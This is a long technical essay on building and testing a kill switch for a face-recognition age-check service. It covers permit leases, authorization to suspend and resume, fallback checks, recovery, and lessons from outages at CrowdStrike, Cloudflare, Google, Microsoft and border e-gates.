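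An intruder with administrator rights can delete these checks from the serving machine, so the machine attaches its permit to each answer. The gateway rejects any answer whose permit has expired by the gateway's own clock, and client websites can do the same. The intruder can still attach a current permit to false answers, but for at most a minute after the permit server stops signing.

The intruder can also fake the hash, so the permit server should itself send test pictures with known correct scores through the gateway and refuse to sign if the returned scores are wrong twice in a row.

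### How many more answers get out

Let $r$ be the number of predictions per second, $L$ the length of a permit, and $d$ the delay between the decision to suspend and the moment the permit server stops signing. In the worst case, the server signs one last permit just before it stops. The number of answers that still get out is then

$$N = r(L+d) = 2.3 \times (60+5) \approx 150.$$

The average is a little lower, at about 127 answers released, because the permit is renewed every 20 seconds and so has between 40 and 60 seconds left when signing stops.

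A shorter permit lowers the number but makes the service more dependent on the permit server. The table below keeps the delay at five seconds and assumes that a serving machine retries every second after a failed renewal.

| Length of permit | Renewed every | Answers after the decision, at most | Interruption that the service can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 seconds | 35 | About 7 seconds |
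| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 150 | About 40 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 100 seconds | 700 | About 200 seconds |

A sixty-second permit is reasonable for the age-check company, because a permit server needs time to restart and networks often fail for a few seconds. A ten-second permit would prevent at most 115 more answers per suspension. Checking the hash every ten minutes can already let out 1,400 answers, and checking every five minutes would prevent up to 700 of those, so the company should shorten that interval before it shortens the permit.

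The 65 seconds are a firm limit if the gateway enforces the permits, but the figure of 150 answers also assumes normal traffic. Someone who has tampered with the model and expects a suspension could send a few thousand requests in the last minute. Limiting request rates at the gateway would prevent most of this.

### Requests in progress and stored results

If a prediction takes two seconds, about five are in progress when the permit expires. The second check in the pseudocode discards their answers. Returning these answers would do little harm if the alarms came from cameras, but after tampering the answers are as doubtful as any others.

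Suspending predictions interrupts more people when sessions are longer. With the active liveness check that averaged 23 seconds in the DHS tests, about 53 visitors would be partway through at any moment. The web page should tell them immediately that the check has stopped. The host should also delete any queued pictures, or it will keep them longer than visitors expect and send some results after people have left.

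If the gateway stores recent predictions to reduce computation, it may keep returning them while the model is suspended. AdvQDet, the detector that answers suspicious requests with earlier predictions, could do the same. Every component that returns predictions therefore has to check for a current permit, even if it never runs the model.

A client website may also store a visitor's passing result for 30 days. Suspension doesn't cancel that result, so a minor who got in through a tampered model keeps access for a month. The company can prepare by numbering each answer and recording which server and permit it came from. If a ten-minute hash check finds altered weights, the company can send its clients a list of up to 1,550 doubtful answers so they can recheck those visitors.

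### Several servers and offline devices

Leases work well with many servers. Each server needs its own permit, so the permit server can isolate one machine by not renewing its permit, while the others continue. Leases also cover the extra servers that cloud systems start automatically when traffic rises. A new server can't return predictions until it has a permit, whereas one controlled by an application flag might start in the "on" position during a suspension.

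A second permit server would keep the service running if the first one failed, but it could also keep the model running after a suspension. If the network splits and only one server receives the order to stop, the other goes on signing permits. One solution is to run three servers and require signatures from two of them on every permit. The service can then survive the failure of any one server, and suspending any two is enough to stop it.

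The app is harder to control because the phone's owner can change it. The company could give each phone a one-day permit, which would stop people from using flight mode to keep an old permission, but the owner could still remove the check. It would be better to control the single-use number that the company's server sends for each result. During a suspension, the app can still estimate ages, but the server stops issuing these numbers, and client websites reject any result without one.

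This doesn't work for a device that acts on its own predictions, such as a face-recognition lock. If the lock makes 500 checks a day and has a 24-hour permit, it can make up to 500 more after a suspension. A one-hour permit limits this to the number of checks in the busiest hour, but the lock will stop recognizing people whenever it loses its connection for an hour. The right permit length depends on how reliable the network is and whether people have another way in.

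### Keeping the switch away from the intruder

The lease gives no protection if the same password controls both the model and the permit server. The permit server needs its own cloud account and administrator credentials, and those credentials should not work on any serving machine. The server should accept only permit requests, alarms, and orders to suspend or resume, and it should run as little other software as possible.

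The signing key needs the most protection. If it were in a collection of keys like the one stolen from Hugging Face, an intruder could issue permits for months. The company should keep it in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the permit server could still have the module sign permits, but only until the company removes the intruder or disconnects the server.

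Shared tools can undo this separation. If one build system installs software on both the serving machines and the permit server, an intruder who controls the build system controls both. Backup software with administrator rights on both creates the same risk. The company should install the permit server's software separately, even though this makes each update more work.

Alarms must travel from the serving machines to the permit server, and an intruder can forge or suppress them. A forged alarm could cause a false suspension, but a suppressed one is usually worse because the altered model keeps running. This is another reason for the permit server to run its own tests.

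The lease also lets someone stop the model when nobody can log in to anything. Unplugging the permit servers ends predictions within a minute and leaves the memory of the serving machines intact for investigators.

### Who may suspend and who may resume

Suspending the model should be much easier than resuming it. Any engineer on duty and the trigger rule should each be able to suspend it without further approval. If a second person had to agree, the attack would continue until the company found one. The engineer should be able to suspend the model without the company's ordinary login system, for example with a separate hardware token, because the intruder may have taken over that system or the company may have shut it down.

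Resuming the model should take two people, because an intruder who can resume it alone can undo the suspension. NIST lists this requirement, called dual authorization, among its access controls. Each person signs the order to resume with their own token, and the permit server accepts it only with both signatures. Neither token should work on the serving machines. The permit server must also store the suspension on disk, so that restarting the server doesn't turn the model back on. If the server can't read the stored record, it should treat the model as suspended.

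Under this arrangement, one careless or malicious employee can turn away 8,300 visitors an hour. At 4 a.m., an hour's wait for the second approver blocks about 2,100 predictions, even if the first person already knows that the alarm was false. The company can shorten the wait by keeping two approvers on call, but it shouldn't do so by giving one person both tokens.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will also require operators of remote identification systems to have two competent people confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control. This rule limits the damage from a wrong prediction, but it doesn't govern who may stop the system.

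### Records that survive an intrusion

After a suspension, the company has to work out what happened, and an intruder has good reason to delete the evidence. The permit server should record every permit it signs or refuses, every alarm it receives, the rule or person behind each suspension, and the names of the two people who ended it. These entries don't need to contain faces, and they take up very little space, since one permit every 20 seconds comes to 4,320 permit entries a day for each server.

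NIST lists several ways to protect such records, including write-once storage, a physically separate system, cryptographic protection, and a machine with a different operating system. The company could use the first two and link the entries so that changes show. If $e_i$ is a new entry and $h_{i-1}$ the code computed for the previous one, the log stores

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $H$ is a hash function. Changing or deleting entry 40 changes the codes of every later entry.

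An intruder who controls the log can recompute all the codes, so somebody else needs a copy of the latest one. The permit server can include the latest code in each permit it sends to the gateway and to client websites, where the intruder can't alter it. The company can later compare its log with its clients' copies.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* describes a procedure that is also sensible for companies it wouldn't cover. After a government order, a covered company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The age-check company can confirm its own suspensions by sending a test picture through the gateway after 65 seconds and recording the refusal.

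### Precedents in hardware and phones

Some cryptographic hardware has long had an automatic switch. A hardware security module may have sensors in its case and a small battery. If someone opens the cover, a circuit erases the keys without needing a person or a network connection. The US standard for such devices, FIPS 140-3, requires this kind of response at its higher security levels. Card payment terminals work similarly.

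A kiosk could use the same method by keeping the key to its model in a tamper-responsive chip. Opening the case would erase the key, leaving the encrypted model file useless to a thief. The chip wouldn't react to someone who held a mask in front of the camera or connected a false video source through a cable outside the case. A false alarm is also expensive, because a technician has to visit and load a new key. The method therefore suits a sensor that rarely gives false alarms, such as a switch under the cover, but is a poor response to a liveness alarm.

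Phones are the nearest precedent for switching off a face model. An iPhone disables face unlock after five failed matches, after a restart, and after 48 hours without being unlocked. The owner can also disable it by holding down two buttons. In each case, face unlock stays off until someone enters the passcode. The 48-hour rule works much like a lease, and the buttons are a manual switch that one person can use quickly. The limit on failed matches corresponds to another of NIST's controls, which limits biometric attempts.

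Apple puts the chance that a random stranger's face will unlock the phone below one in a million, so the limit of five tries gives a stranger less than one chance in 200,000. The limit offers less protection against a good mask of the owner, which may work the first time.

These precedents show that automatic suspension is practical when a device serves one owner who has a passcode, or when a sensor almost never raises a false alarm. A server that checks 200,000 strangers a day has neither advantage. No published field evaluation measures how many attacks such a switch stops for face models or how often it suspends them needlessly, so the permit lengths and delays above come from calculation rather than field data.

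## Running without the model and bringing it back

While the age-check company's model is suspended, about 139 people a minute still arrive at its clients' websites. The company and its clients should agree on how to handle these visitors before connecting the switch, because they are unlikely to decide well in the first ten minutes of an attack.

### Choosing a substitute

The simplest choice is to refuse everyone, which stops the attacker but also turns away every honest visitor. Queueing works when people can wait. Someone opening a bank account can usually come back tomorrow, but a visitor to a gambling site will probably go to another one. A queue should hold each person's place but not their photograph, or the host will accumulate photographs of faces, including some from the attack.

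Another method, such as a passcode or an identity document, keeps the service running for people who have one. Staff can handle unusual cases but are slow and expensive. Letting everyone in makes sense only if a wrongly admitted person can do little harm.

Some services can also offer limited access. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish sites that must block minors from services that only give them safer settings. A gambling site must block minors, so it can't offer limited access, but a service that only changes settings can give everyone the safer ones during a suspension. Adults then lose a few features for an hour, and minors gain no extra access.

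The right choice depends on the use:

| Use | While the model is off | If the system failed open | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone unlock | The owner types a passcode | Anyone holding the phone could get in | People who find typing difficult or have forgotten the code |
| Age check | Visitors show other proof, or get safer settings | Every minor would get in | Adults without documents |
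| Bank onboarding (opening an account) | The application waits for staff | Fraudsters could open accounts in other people's names | People who need an account for wages or rent, especially if they can't reach a branch |
| Border gate | An officer checks the passport | Travellers could enter unchecked | Everyone in the queue, especially people who can't stand for long |

All four should fail closed, but the first and last have much better substitutes than the other two. The UK government guidance *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* explains that border officers already see the people whom the gates can't clear, so the staffed desk is open every day.

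Documents are a worse substitute. EFF points out that millions of people have no government ID and that others don't look like their ID photo. It also calls face-based age estimates notoriously unreliable for people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities, so neither method works well for some people. The age-check company should therefore offer at least two substitutes. Rescorla and colleagues recommend letting users choose between methods because this protects privacy better than a fixed order.

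Some people can't use the check that replaces a suspended model. The Connexion's *Older Britons struggle with EES due to faded fingerprints* quotes EU border rules that exempt anyone who physically can't give fingerprints and require procedures that protect the person's dignity. An operator could reasonably apply the same principle to face checks and keep a few trained staff for people who have no other option.

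### How much work the substitute has to do

During a 30-minute suspension, the company has to handle about 4,170 checks without the model. Reviewing them by hand at two minutes each would take 139 staff hours. Keeping up with arrivals would take 278 reviewers. Twenty reviewers would need seven hours to clear the backlog, and by then most visitors would have left. If only 5% of visitors needed manual review, 14 reviewers could keep up.

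Automated document checks can handle more people, but a suspension multiplies the load by eleven, because only about 13 visitors a minute need other proof on a normal day. If the company's contract with its document checker covers 50 checks a minute, nearly two thirds of visitors will get no answer during a suspension.

### When border systems stopped

Border systems provide the best public record of what happens when automated checks stop. None of the following cases began with a confirmed attack.

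In May 2024, the UK's face-recognition passport gates failed for more than four hours. BBC's *Passport e-gates back online after outage causes delays at UK airports* puts the number of gates at more than 270, and staff had to process passengers by hand. Travolution's *Airport e-gates back online after 'nationwide issue' blamed for disruption* reports that the Home Office said it activated its contingency plan within six minutes, but long queues still formed. The fault also affected border systems at Belfast International Airport, which has no such gates, so staffed desks may depend on the same network as the gates they replace.

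Malaysia had a longer failure in 2025. At about noon on July 18, more than 200 automated immigration gates stopped working for foreigners, but Malaysian passport holders could still use theirs (The Star, *Autogate glitch causes chaos at KLIA and Johor checkpoints*, 2025). Officials blamed a mismatch between the immigration database and an international enforcement database (Malay Mail, 2025). They opened manual counters and a lane for people who wanted to turn back to Singapore, but tens of thousands of people still waited over four hours at the main crossing in Johor (VnExpress, *'Worst ever' autogate glitch at Malaysia's major checkpoints*). The last gates there were working again by 10 p.m. on July 19, about 34 hours after the failure began.

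The head of the border agency said about 200,000 foreign travellers were affected at that crossing on the first day and 180,000 on the second, and credited public warnings for the drop. The warnings may have helped, but comparing a Friday with a Saturday is weak evidence. Investigators were still considering sabotage or hacking during the outage, so operators may have to run a substitute for hours before they know whether anyone attacked them.

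Portugal deliberately suspended the European Union's Entry/Exit System (EES), which records the faces and fingerprints of short-stay visitors from outside the EU, at Lisbon airport in December 2025 because of queues. Waits there had reportedly reached seven hours (Euronews, 2026). The Government of Portugal's *Contingency measures strengthened at Humberto Delgado airport* announced a three-month suspension, 30% more border equipment and extra staff from the National Republican Guard. Lisbon resumed testing the system in mid-January, according to Travelling for Business.

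Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports* reports that the full launch of the EU's Entry/Exit System in April 2026 caused waits of two to three hours, and that some airports stopped enrolling biometrics. Which?'s *Entry/Exit System update* reports that one flight from Milan to Manchester left behind more than 100 passengers who were stuck in the queues. During suspensions, officers could stamp passports and upload the data later.

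Here the substitute was faster than the biometric system, so airports had a reason to keep using the substitute. The European Commission rejected calls for a general suspension over the summer, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*. The legal right to pause the checks expired on September 6, but Liang (2026) reports in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* that officials then informally allowed further delay with no end date. A temporary suspension can easily become permanent if nobody has to justify continuing it.

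### The downgrade problem

If the substitute is easier to fool than the model, an attacker gains by having the model switched off. Let $p_m$ and $p_s$ be the attacker's chances of getting past the model and the substitute. Let $n$ be the number of attempts during the suspension, $v$ the value of each success, and $C$ the cost of provoking the suspension. Provoking it pays when

$$n\,v\,(p_s - p_m) > C.$$

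Suppose someone sells age-check bypasses to 500 minors at \$20 each, payable on success. If 10% get past the model and 60% get past a hurried document check, a suspension earns the seller an extra \$5,000. If the trigger rule is badly designed, the seller can cause a suspension by holding up enough printed photographs, which costs almost nothing. The company can't rely on raising this cost, $C$, so it has to make the substitute check about as strong as the model.

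The comparison should use the model's performance against real attackers. TechSpot reports that some people in the UK got past face checks with a video game's photo mode. If an injection tool succeeds nine times in ten, even a mediocre document check is better.

A phone's passcode is safe as a fallback mainly because it is always available, so turning off face unlock doesn't give a thief a new way in. With ten guesses, a thief has one chance in 100,000 of finding a random six-digit code and one in 1,000 of finding a four-digit one. The four-digit code is much weaker than face unlock, but the thief could have tried it even with face unlock on. However, a thief can learn the code by holding the phone up to their own face until it requires the passcode, putting it back, and watching the owner type.

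The age-check company also offers document upload in normal operation, to visitors who look younger than 25, so a minor gains nothing from a suspension unless the company relaxes the document check to cope with the extra load. The company would be most tempted to stop comparing the photograph on the document with a live selfie, which would let a minor pass with a borrowed card. However, that comparison relies on another face model and the same camera, so someone who can inject false video may be able to fool both models. For bank onboarding, having staff see the applicant in person is a safer response to an injection attack, although it takes longer and is hard on people who can't travel.

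### Document upload and the Discord leak

Uploaded documents are also worth stealing. In the 2025 Discord break-in, attackers stole documents from users who had disputed a decision about their age. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), its support contractor, 5CA, used the documents to review appeals, and the attackers wanted a ransom. The hackers claimed to have more than two million photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord's figure is about 70,000 users, so each would have had to send about 30 photographs, which seems unlikely.

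This leak came from appeals in ordinary operation, and documents would accumulate much faster during a suspension. If every visitor to the age-check company's clients uploaded a document and the company deleted none, it would hold 70,000 after about eight and a half hours. Someone who wants to steal documents would then have a good reason to trigger a suspension first.

The company can prevent most of this by deleting each document once it has made a decision. If each decision takes ten minutes, it holds about 1,400 documents at a time. It also has to keep documents out of support tickets, because frustrated visitors will try to send them that way. EFF reports that Discord has stopped routing documents through its general ticketing system and now uses specialist suppliers, which EFF calls an improvement but not a complete solution.

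### Recovery in order

After tampering or a break-in, the company should work through these steps before it returns to full service:

| Step | What the company does | When it can move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Copies memory, logs and permit records to separate storage | Someone has hashed the copies and confirmed that they open |
| 2. Find the cause | Works out how the intruder got in, and when | The explanation fits every alarm, and engineers have closed the entry route |
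| 3. Rebuild | Sets up new servers from a signed release that predates the intrusion | Hashes match, and known-answer tests return the recorded scores |
| 4. Replace credentials | Issues new keys to the new servers | The old keys no longer work |
| 5. Recheck predictions | Lists every result made between the compromise and the suspension | Clients have cancelled the stored passes on the list |
| 6. Restart in part | Sends a share of traffic to the model | Alarms and refusals are at normal rates after 10,000 checks |
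| 7. Restore fully | Gets two people's approval and reopens the model to everyone | A day at full traffic shows nothing unusual |

The company should cancel stolen credentials immediately, as Discord did when it revoked its contractor's access. It should issue new ones only after rebuilding, because an intruder still on an old server could read them.

If nobody can find the cause quickly, the company can rebuild everything the intruder could have reached and assume that the compromise began at the last point when it can show the system was clean. If the intruder may have controlled the build system, the company needs to use an older release or build a new one on clean machines.

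Rebuilding the servers does not stop an attack made through the camera, because the attack never compromised them. If the company restarts the same model, the same attack tool will work again. The company should restart predictions only when a new check catches recordings of the attack without flagging too many honest visitors.

The share of traffic in step 6 matters more than it may seem. Out of 10,000 checks, the liveness detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate should wrongly flag about 10, give or take 3, so 20 alarms would be a clear warning. A smaller share takes longer to reach 10,000, and everyone outside it has to use the substitute in the meantime:

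| Share sent to the model | Time to reach 10,000 checks | People sent to the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 990,000 |
| 5% | 1 day | 190,000 |
| 25% | About 5 hours | 30,000 |

In every row of the table, about 10,000 people get a doubtful answer if the model is still compromised. A very small share of traffic is therefore useful only for catching gross failures. At 1%, the model makes 83 predictions in an hour, and about eight should fall below the challenge age. If none do, something is badly wrong. The company could run at 1% for an hour and then move to 25%.

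Border authorities have also restarted automated gates in stages, though without publishing their criteria. Bernama's *Partial e-Gate Operations Restored At BSI And KSAB, Recovery Efforts Ongoing* (2025) reports that 26 of 68 gates at the main Johor crossing and three of 12 at another were working by 6 p.m. on the second day of the Malaysian failure. Singapore's immigration authority, ICA, says that during one outage it recalled off-duty officers to staff manual counters and gradually restored its automated lanes.

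### Rechecking past predictions

If an intruder altered the age-check company's model three days before the suspension, up to 600,000 predictions are doubtful. Checking them by hand at two minutes each would take 20,000 staff hours. The company can't rerun them either, because it has deleted the photographs.

*Entry and use of data by competent authorities* (2017), a chapter of the EU regulation behind the Entry/Exit System (EES), sets out a better method for handling failures of the central system. Border authorities store records locally if they can. If they can't, they write down everything except the biometrics and stamp the passport. The system later marks the record as incomplete, and officers take the missing biometrics at the traveller's next crossing.

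The age-check company can likewise ask its clients to cancel doubtful passes, so that those visitors are checked again on their next visit. If their return visits are spread over a month, this adds at most 20,000 checks a day on average, or 10% of normal traffic. Anyone a client let in without a check during the suspension should also be marked for a new check.

Other uses need faster action. A bank should stop outgoing transfers from doubtful accounts until it has identified their owners, because stolen money may be gone by the next login. A border agency may not see a traveller again until departure, so it should examine the riskiest entries first.

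Incomplete records can also cause harm if software treats them as complete. The EU's rules for phasing in the EES, published on EUR-Lex, told authorities to disregard the system's automatic list of people who had overstayed. The age-check company should similarly pause any automatic account bans that rely on the doubtful predictions.

### The case against automatic restart

While the model is off, its image detectors may receive no new pictures, so a lack of alarms doesn't show that the attacker has gone. If a timer restarts the model after ten minutes, an attacker with a working injection tool only has to wait. An extortionist can trigger the suspension again after each restart and keep the service down for most of the day. If someone has tampered with the model, an automatic restart could put the altered version back into use.

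The best argument for a timer is the disruption that false suspensions cause, especially at night, when approvers may take an hour to respond. The company can reduce that delay by having software compare the hashes, run the known-answer tests and summarize the alarms, so that the two approvers only have to make the decision. A timer is fine for ending milder measures, such as a second check for every visitor, because the model and its detectors are still running.

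For several months after the full launch, the EES rules let a country suspend biometric registration at a crossing for up to six hours at a time because of queues. A fixed limit suits queues because they usually shrink by themselves, but an attack may last longer. The company could instead review the suspension at six hours and require a senior manager to give written reasons for keeping the model off any longer.

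### Telling clients, users and regulators

Clients need to hear about the suspension first, because they have to switch to the substitute. The message should give its start time, the range of doubtful results and the expected duration, but not the details of the trigger rule. Visitors need to know that the check is unavailable and that they haven't failed it.

The EES rules similarly required countries to notify the European Commission and the EU agency that runs the system within six hours of the start of a suspension, giving the reason and the expected or actual duration. Countries also had to report when the problem ended, and to inform airports and carriers where relevant.

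Stolen face images or documents create separate legal duties. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organization must report a personal-data breach to the regulator within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A suspension after a burst of false faces wouldn't normally trigger these duties, but the theft of uploaded documents would.

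Discord notified data-protection authorities and the police, and began emailing affected users to tell them whether their identity documents may have been exposed. It also named the address it would write from and said it wouldn't phone, which helps users recognize fraudsters who exploit the news. Discord disclosed the break-in on October 3 and gave the figure of 70,000 within a week. The age-check company should likewise send its first notice before it has a final count, and correct the number later.

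## How the switch fails, and how to test it

The age-check company may face a real attack that requires its kill switch only once in several years, so it can't tell from ordinary operation whether the switch works. The switch can fail by leaving a compromised model running or by turning off a model that nobody has attacked.

### The switch doesn't fire

A sensor can stop detecting attacks while still sending its regular status reports. This can happen if a software update moves the weights to a new folder and the sensor keeps monitoring the old one. The fault then looks the same as a period without attacks. To catch it, the company can run a harmless program that opens a decoy copy of the weights at random times each day, and treat a missing alarm as a fault. To test this check, an engineer stops events from reaching the sensor, leaves its status reports running, and times how long it takes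 anyone to notice.

An alarm can also fail to reach the person on duty. On November 12, 2026, a defect in Windows made gateway servers for Microsoft 365 stop responding. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists email, the chat service Teams and the security product Defender among the affected services, and *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) notes concerns about the delivery of critical security alerts. A company that relied on Defender to detect intruders and on email or Teams to call an engineer could have lost both at once. The age-check company should send each alarm by two routes that share no supplier, and repeat it until a person acknowledges it. It can test this by blocking one route without warning and checking whether the person on duty still responds.

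Finally, a server may miss the order to stop. Leases prevent this only on machines that check permits or send their answers through the gateway, and a forgotten test server may do neither. Nobody will notice until someone gets predictions from its old address during a suspension. The company can find such servers by checking its cloud bills. During a drill, it should send a picture to every address it has ever used and confirm that none returns a prediction. For copies of the app's model, it should submit a result without a current single-use number and confirm that client websites reject it.

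### The switch fires late, or only seems to fire

In June 2025, a policy change crashed part of Google Cloud around the world. According to Google's incident report, which Ventrata reproduces, engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. But they still had to prepare the "red button" that would disable the faulty part. It was ready after about 25 minutes, and the rollout finished within 40.

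The age-check company makes about 5,600 predictions in 40 minutes. Its 60-second permits limit the number released after the decision to suspend to about 150, but they don't limit the number released before it, and that period may be much longer. The company should therefore measure the full time from the first wrong answer to the last, which it can do by loading altered weights onto a test server behind the real gateway.

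A switch may also appear to work while a cache that doesn't check permits keeps returning stored answers. The control screen shows "suspended" and the system refuses new pictures, so a test that uses only new pictures will miss this fault. To find it, an engineer has to send a picture shortly before the suspension and send the same one again during it.

### The switch fires without cause

Broken cameras, bad luck, and the company's own security work can all cause false suspensions. In April 2025, Windows administrators reported mass lockouts of accounts in Microsoft's login service. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), Microsoft discovered that it was mistakenly logging some users' login tokens, cancelled the tokens as a precaution, and then "inadvertently" generated alerts that those users' credentials had leaked. The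 affected accounts had unique passwords, and one administrator found no risky logins.

The age-check company's trigger rule suspends the model when someone steals credentials that can change it. If the company replaced its keys after a minor mistake, a detector might flag the mass cancellation as theft. Such a false alarm would show up as many alarms of one kind, soon after planned work, with nothing else unusual. The company could require a second sign of theft, such as a login from an unfamiliar machine, before the rule suspends predictions. A thief who avoids the second sign gains some time, so the first alarm should still alert someone immediately. The company can test the rule by replacing every key on a copy of the system.

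### The switch can't be reset

On November 18, 2025, the internet company Cloudflare had an outage of about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed to fix the problem. Customers who weren't already logged in and had no access token couldn't change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot check, and Turnstile was down.

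The age-check company would have the same problem if its two approvers had to pass a face check by the suspended model to reach the permit server. Such circular dependencies are hard to find by reading the design because each part looks sensible by itself. A useful drill starts with both approvers logged out, the company's normal login system unavailable and one of the usual approvers on holiday.

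The restart can fail too. In some of Google's larger regions, the restarting tasks all hit the same database at once and overloaded it. After a suspension, thousands of visitors' browsers might likewise retry together. The company's web page should wait a random time before each retry, and engineers should test the restart with simulated traffic well above normal.

### Triggering the switch on purpose

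Anyone who knows what trips an automatic switch can use it to shut down the service. Account lockouts have had this problem for decades. MITRE's *CWE-645*, another entry in its catalogue of software weaknesses, describes lockouts so easy to trigger that attackers can deny service to legitimate users. MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high.

Its example is an auction on eBay, which displayed the highest bidder's user name. In the last minutes, a rival could deliberately enter three wrong passwords for that user name. eBay would then lock the account for a while, and the rival could place a higher bid that the victim couldn't answer.

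Suspending a face model locks out everyone, so an attacker might trigger the suspension on purpose. For example, a gambling site's competitor might want the site's age check to fail during a cup final. If eight camera alarms in ten minutes could suspend the model, the competitor would need about seven printed photographs, because honest visitors would set off the other alarm by accident. At a kiosk, radio interference with the camera might work instead of photographs.

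The company's actual rule is safer because it leaves the decision to the person on duty. At night, however, the host suspends the model if nobody answers, so an attacker could try to force a suspension at 4 a.m., when the engineer may be asleep. An attacker could also set off the alarms every night for two weeks. By then, the engineer may approve a return to normal without looking, even during a real attack.

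MITRE suggests three mitigations for lockouts, and all of them can be adapted:

- The lockout can take the attacker's internet address into account as well as the account name. The age-check company could count at most two alarms from any one device or network, so that eight alarms would require at least four sources. This stops a bored teenager, but not someone who rents access to thousands of home connections.
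- The timeout can grow with each failure. This suits a single device or client account, but not the whole model, which shouldn't restart on a timer.
- The login page can make the visitor's computer solve a puzzle instead of locking the account. The puzzle takes an honest visitor a second but makes thousands of attempts expensive. It does little against an attacker who needs only eight.

None of these measures makes it impossible for an attacker to trigger the switch, so the company should also limit what each trigger can do and reserve automatic suspension of the whole model for evidence that is hard to fake. An intruder who corrupts the weights in shared storage just to cause an outage will succeed, but the company would want to suspend the model anyway, because an intruder can write to that storage.

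### What smaller blocks save and what they cost

Suppose the company has 50 client websites with equal traffic. Blocking one client's account affects about 170 visitors an hour, compared with 8,300 for a full suspension. Each site produces few false alarms, so three alarms within ten minutes are suspicious enough to block it. With the detector's usual 200 false alarms a day across all sites, this rule would wrongly block about nine sites a year.

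The drawback of a per-site limit is that an attacker can evade it by moving between sites. Someone who stays at two alarms per site can set off 100 alarms across the 50 sites in ten minutes without getting any site blocked. If the detector catches only one attempt in ten, those 100 alarms represent 1,000 attempts. The company therefore still needs to count alarms across all sites, although that count can trigger a second check instead of a suspension.

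Isolating a server limits the damage from tampering in a similar way. It protects less if the intruder has also altered other servers and the checks haven't found those changes yet, and it uses up spare capacity. If five servers each run at 70% of capacity, isolating one raises the other four to 88%. Isolating a second would push the remaining three to 117%, so they would start to fail too.

When the Microsoft 365 outage began, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the email gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal, but it exposed the Windows defect. As servers stopped responding, the service automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that this overloaded working servers and that repeated connection attempts complicated the recovery.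 The age-check company should let its rule isolate one server automatically. Before isolating a second, the rule should send some visitors to the substitute check so that the remaining servers aren't overloaded.

### What an attacker learns from a suspension

A suspension is visible to anyone who can load a client's website. An attacker can show the camera one printed photograph a minute and count how many it takes to trigger a suspension. False alarms from honest visitors change the count by one or two, but repeating the test a few times gives a good estimate of the threshold, and the attacker can then stay below it. An intruder on a server can similarly change one file at a time and note which change stops the model.

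Replacing suspension with a milder response, a second check for all visitors, doesn't solve the problem because it also reveals the threshold. One remedy is for the host to pick the threshold at random, from seven to ten, for each ten-minute window. The attacker then has to stay below seven to be safe. The random threshold would be reached by chance about nine times a year, compared with five for a fixed threshold of eight.

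Another remedy is a random delay between the alarm and the visible response, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell which attempt triggered the response. In the earlier example of an injection tool that let in 360 minors an hour, a ten-minute delay would let in 60 more. That may be acceptable while the company investigates a few photographs, but if someone has tampered with the weights, suspension should be immediate, even though the intruder will learn that the check works.

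### When security software causes the outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon host sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor new detection rules, and on July 19, 2024, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to large organizations.

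CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July 2024 Windows crashes to a type of rule introduced that February. The rule type had 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the early rules accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never read it. The 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there, so they didn't expose the problem. On July 19, a new rule required a specific value in that field. The program that checked rules before release was also built for 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. Sensors then tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

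The update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it didn't repair the machines that had already crashed, so Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online ten days later.

CrowdStrike has since added the missing check on the number of inputs, and it now tests each field with specific values. It also releases rules in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft announced in *What's next* the general availability on Windows 11 of a new platform that lets security products monitor Windows from outside the kernel. CrowdStrike plans to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, but a CrowdStrike executive describes it as a way to "augment" the existing kernel protection,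 so Falcon will probably keep some code in the kernel.

If the age-check company ran the same sensor on its serving machines and all three permit servers, one bad rule could stop the service and prevent anyone from restarting it. The company should try each update on one serving machine first, and preferably use a different sensor on the permit servers. The trial delays the other machines' protection against new attacks, perhaps by a day, but that seems worthwhile for most updates.

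A kill switch can cause an outage more directly. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare used one to turn off some internal test rules. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the switch had worked before, but nobody had applied it to a rule of this type, which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule. The next piece of code, written many years earlier, tried to read the rule's result and failed because there was none. The change reached the whole network within seconds and caused errors for customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The outage lasted about 25 minutes.

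*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), an engineer's commentary, still strongly supports kill switches, because operators need ways to change a system that behaves unexpectedly. But turning something off can run code that has never run before. Google's red button was a response to a similar fault. Google had released the new code region by region, but the faulty part needed a policy change to run, so it never ran during the staged release (Google's report, quoted in Willison, 2025).

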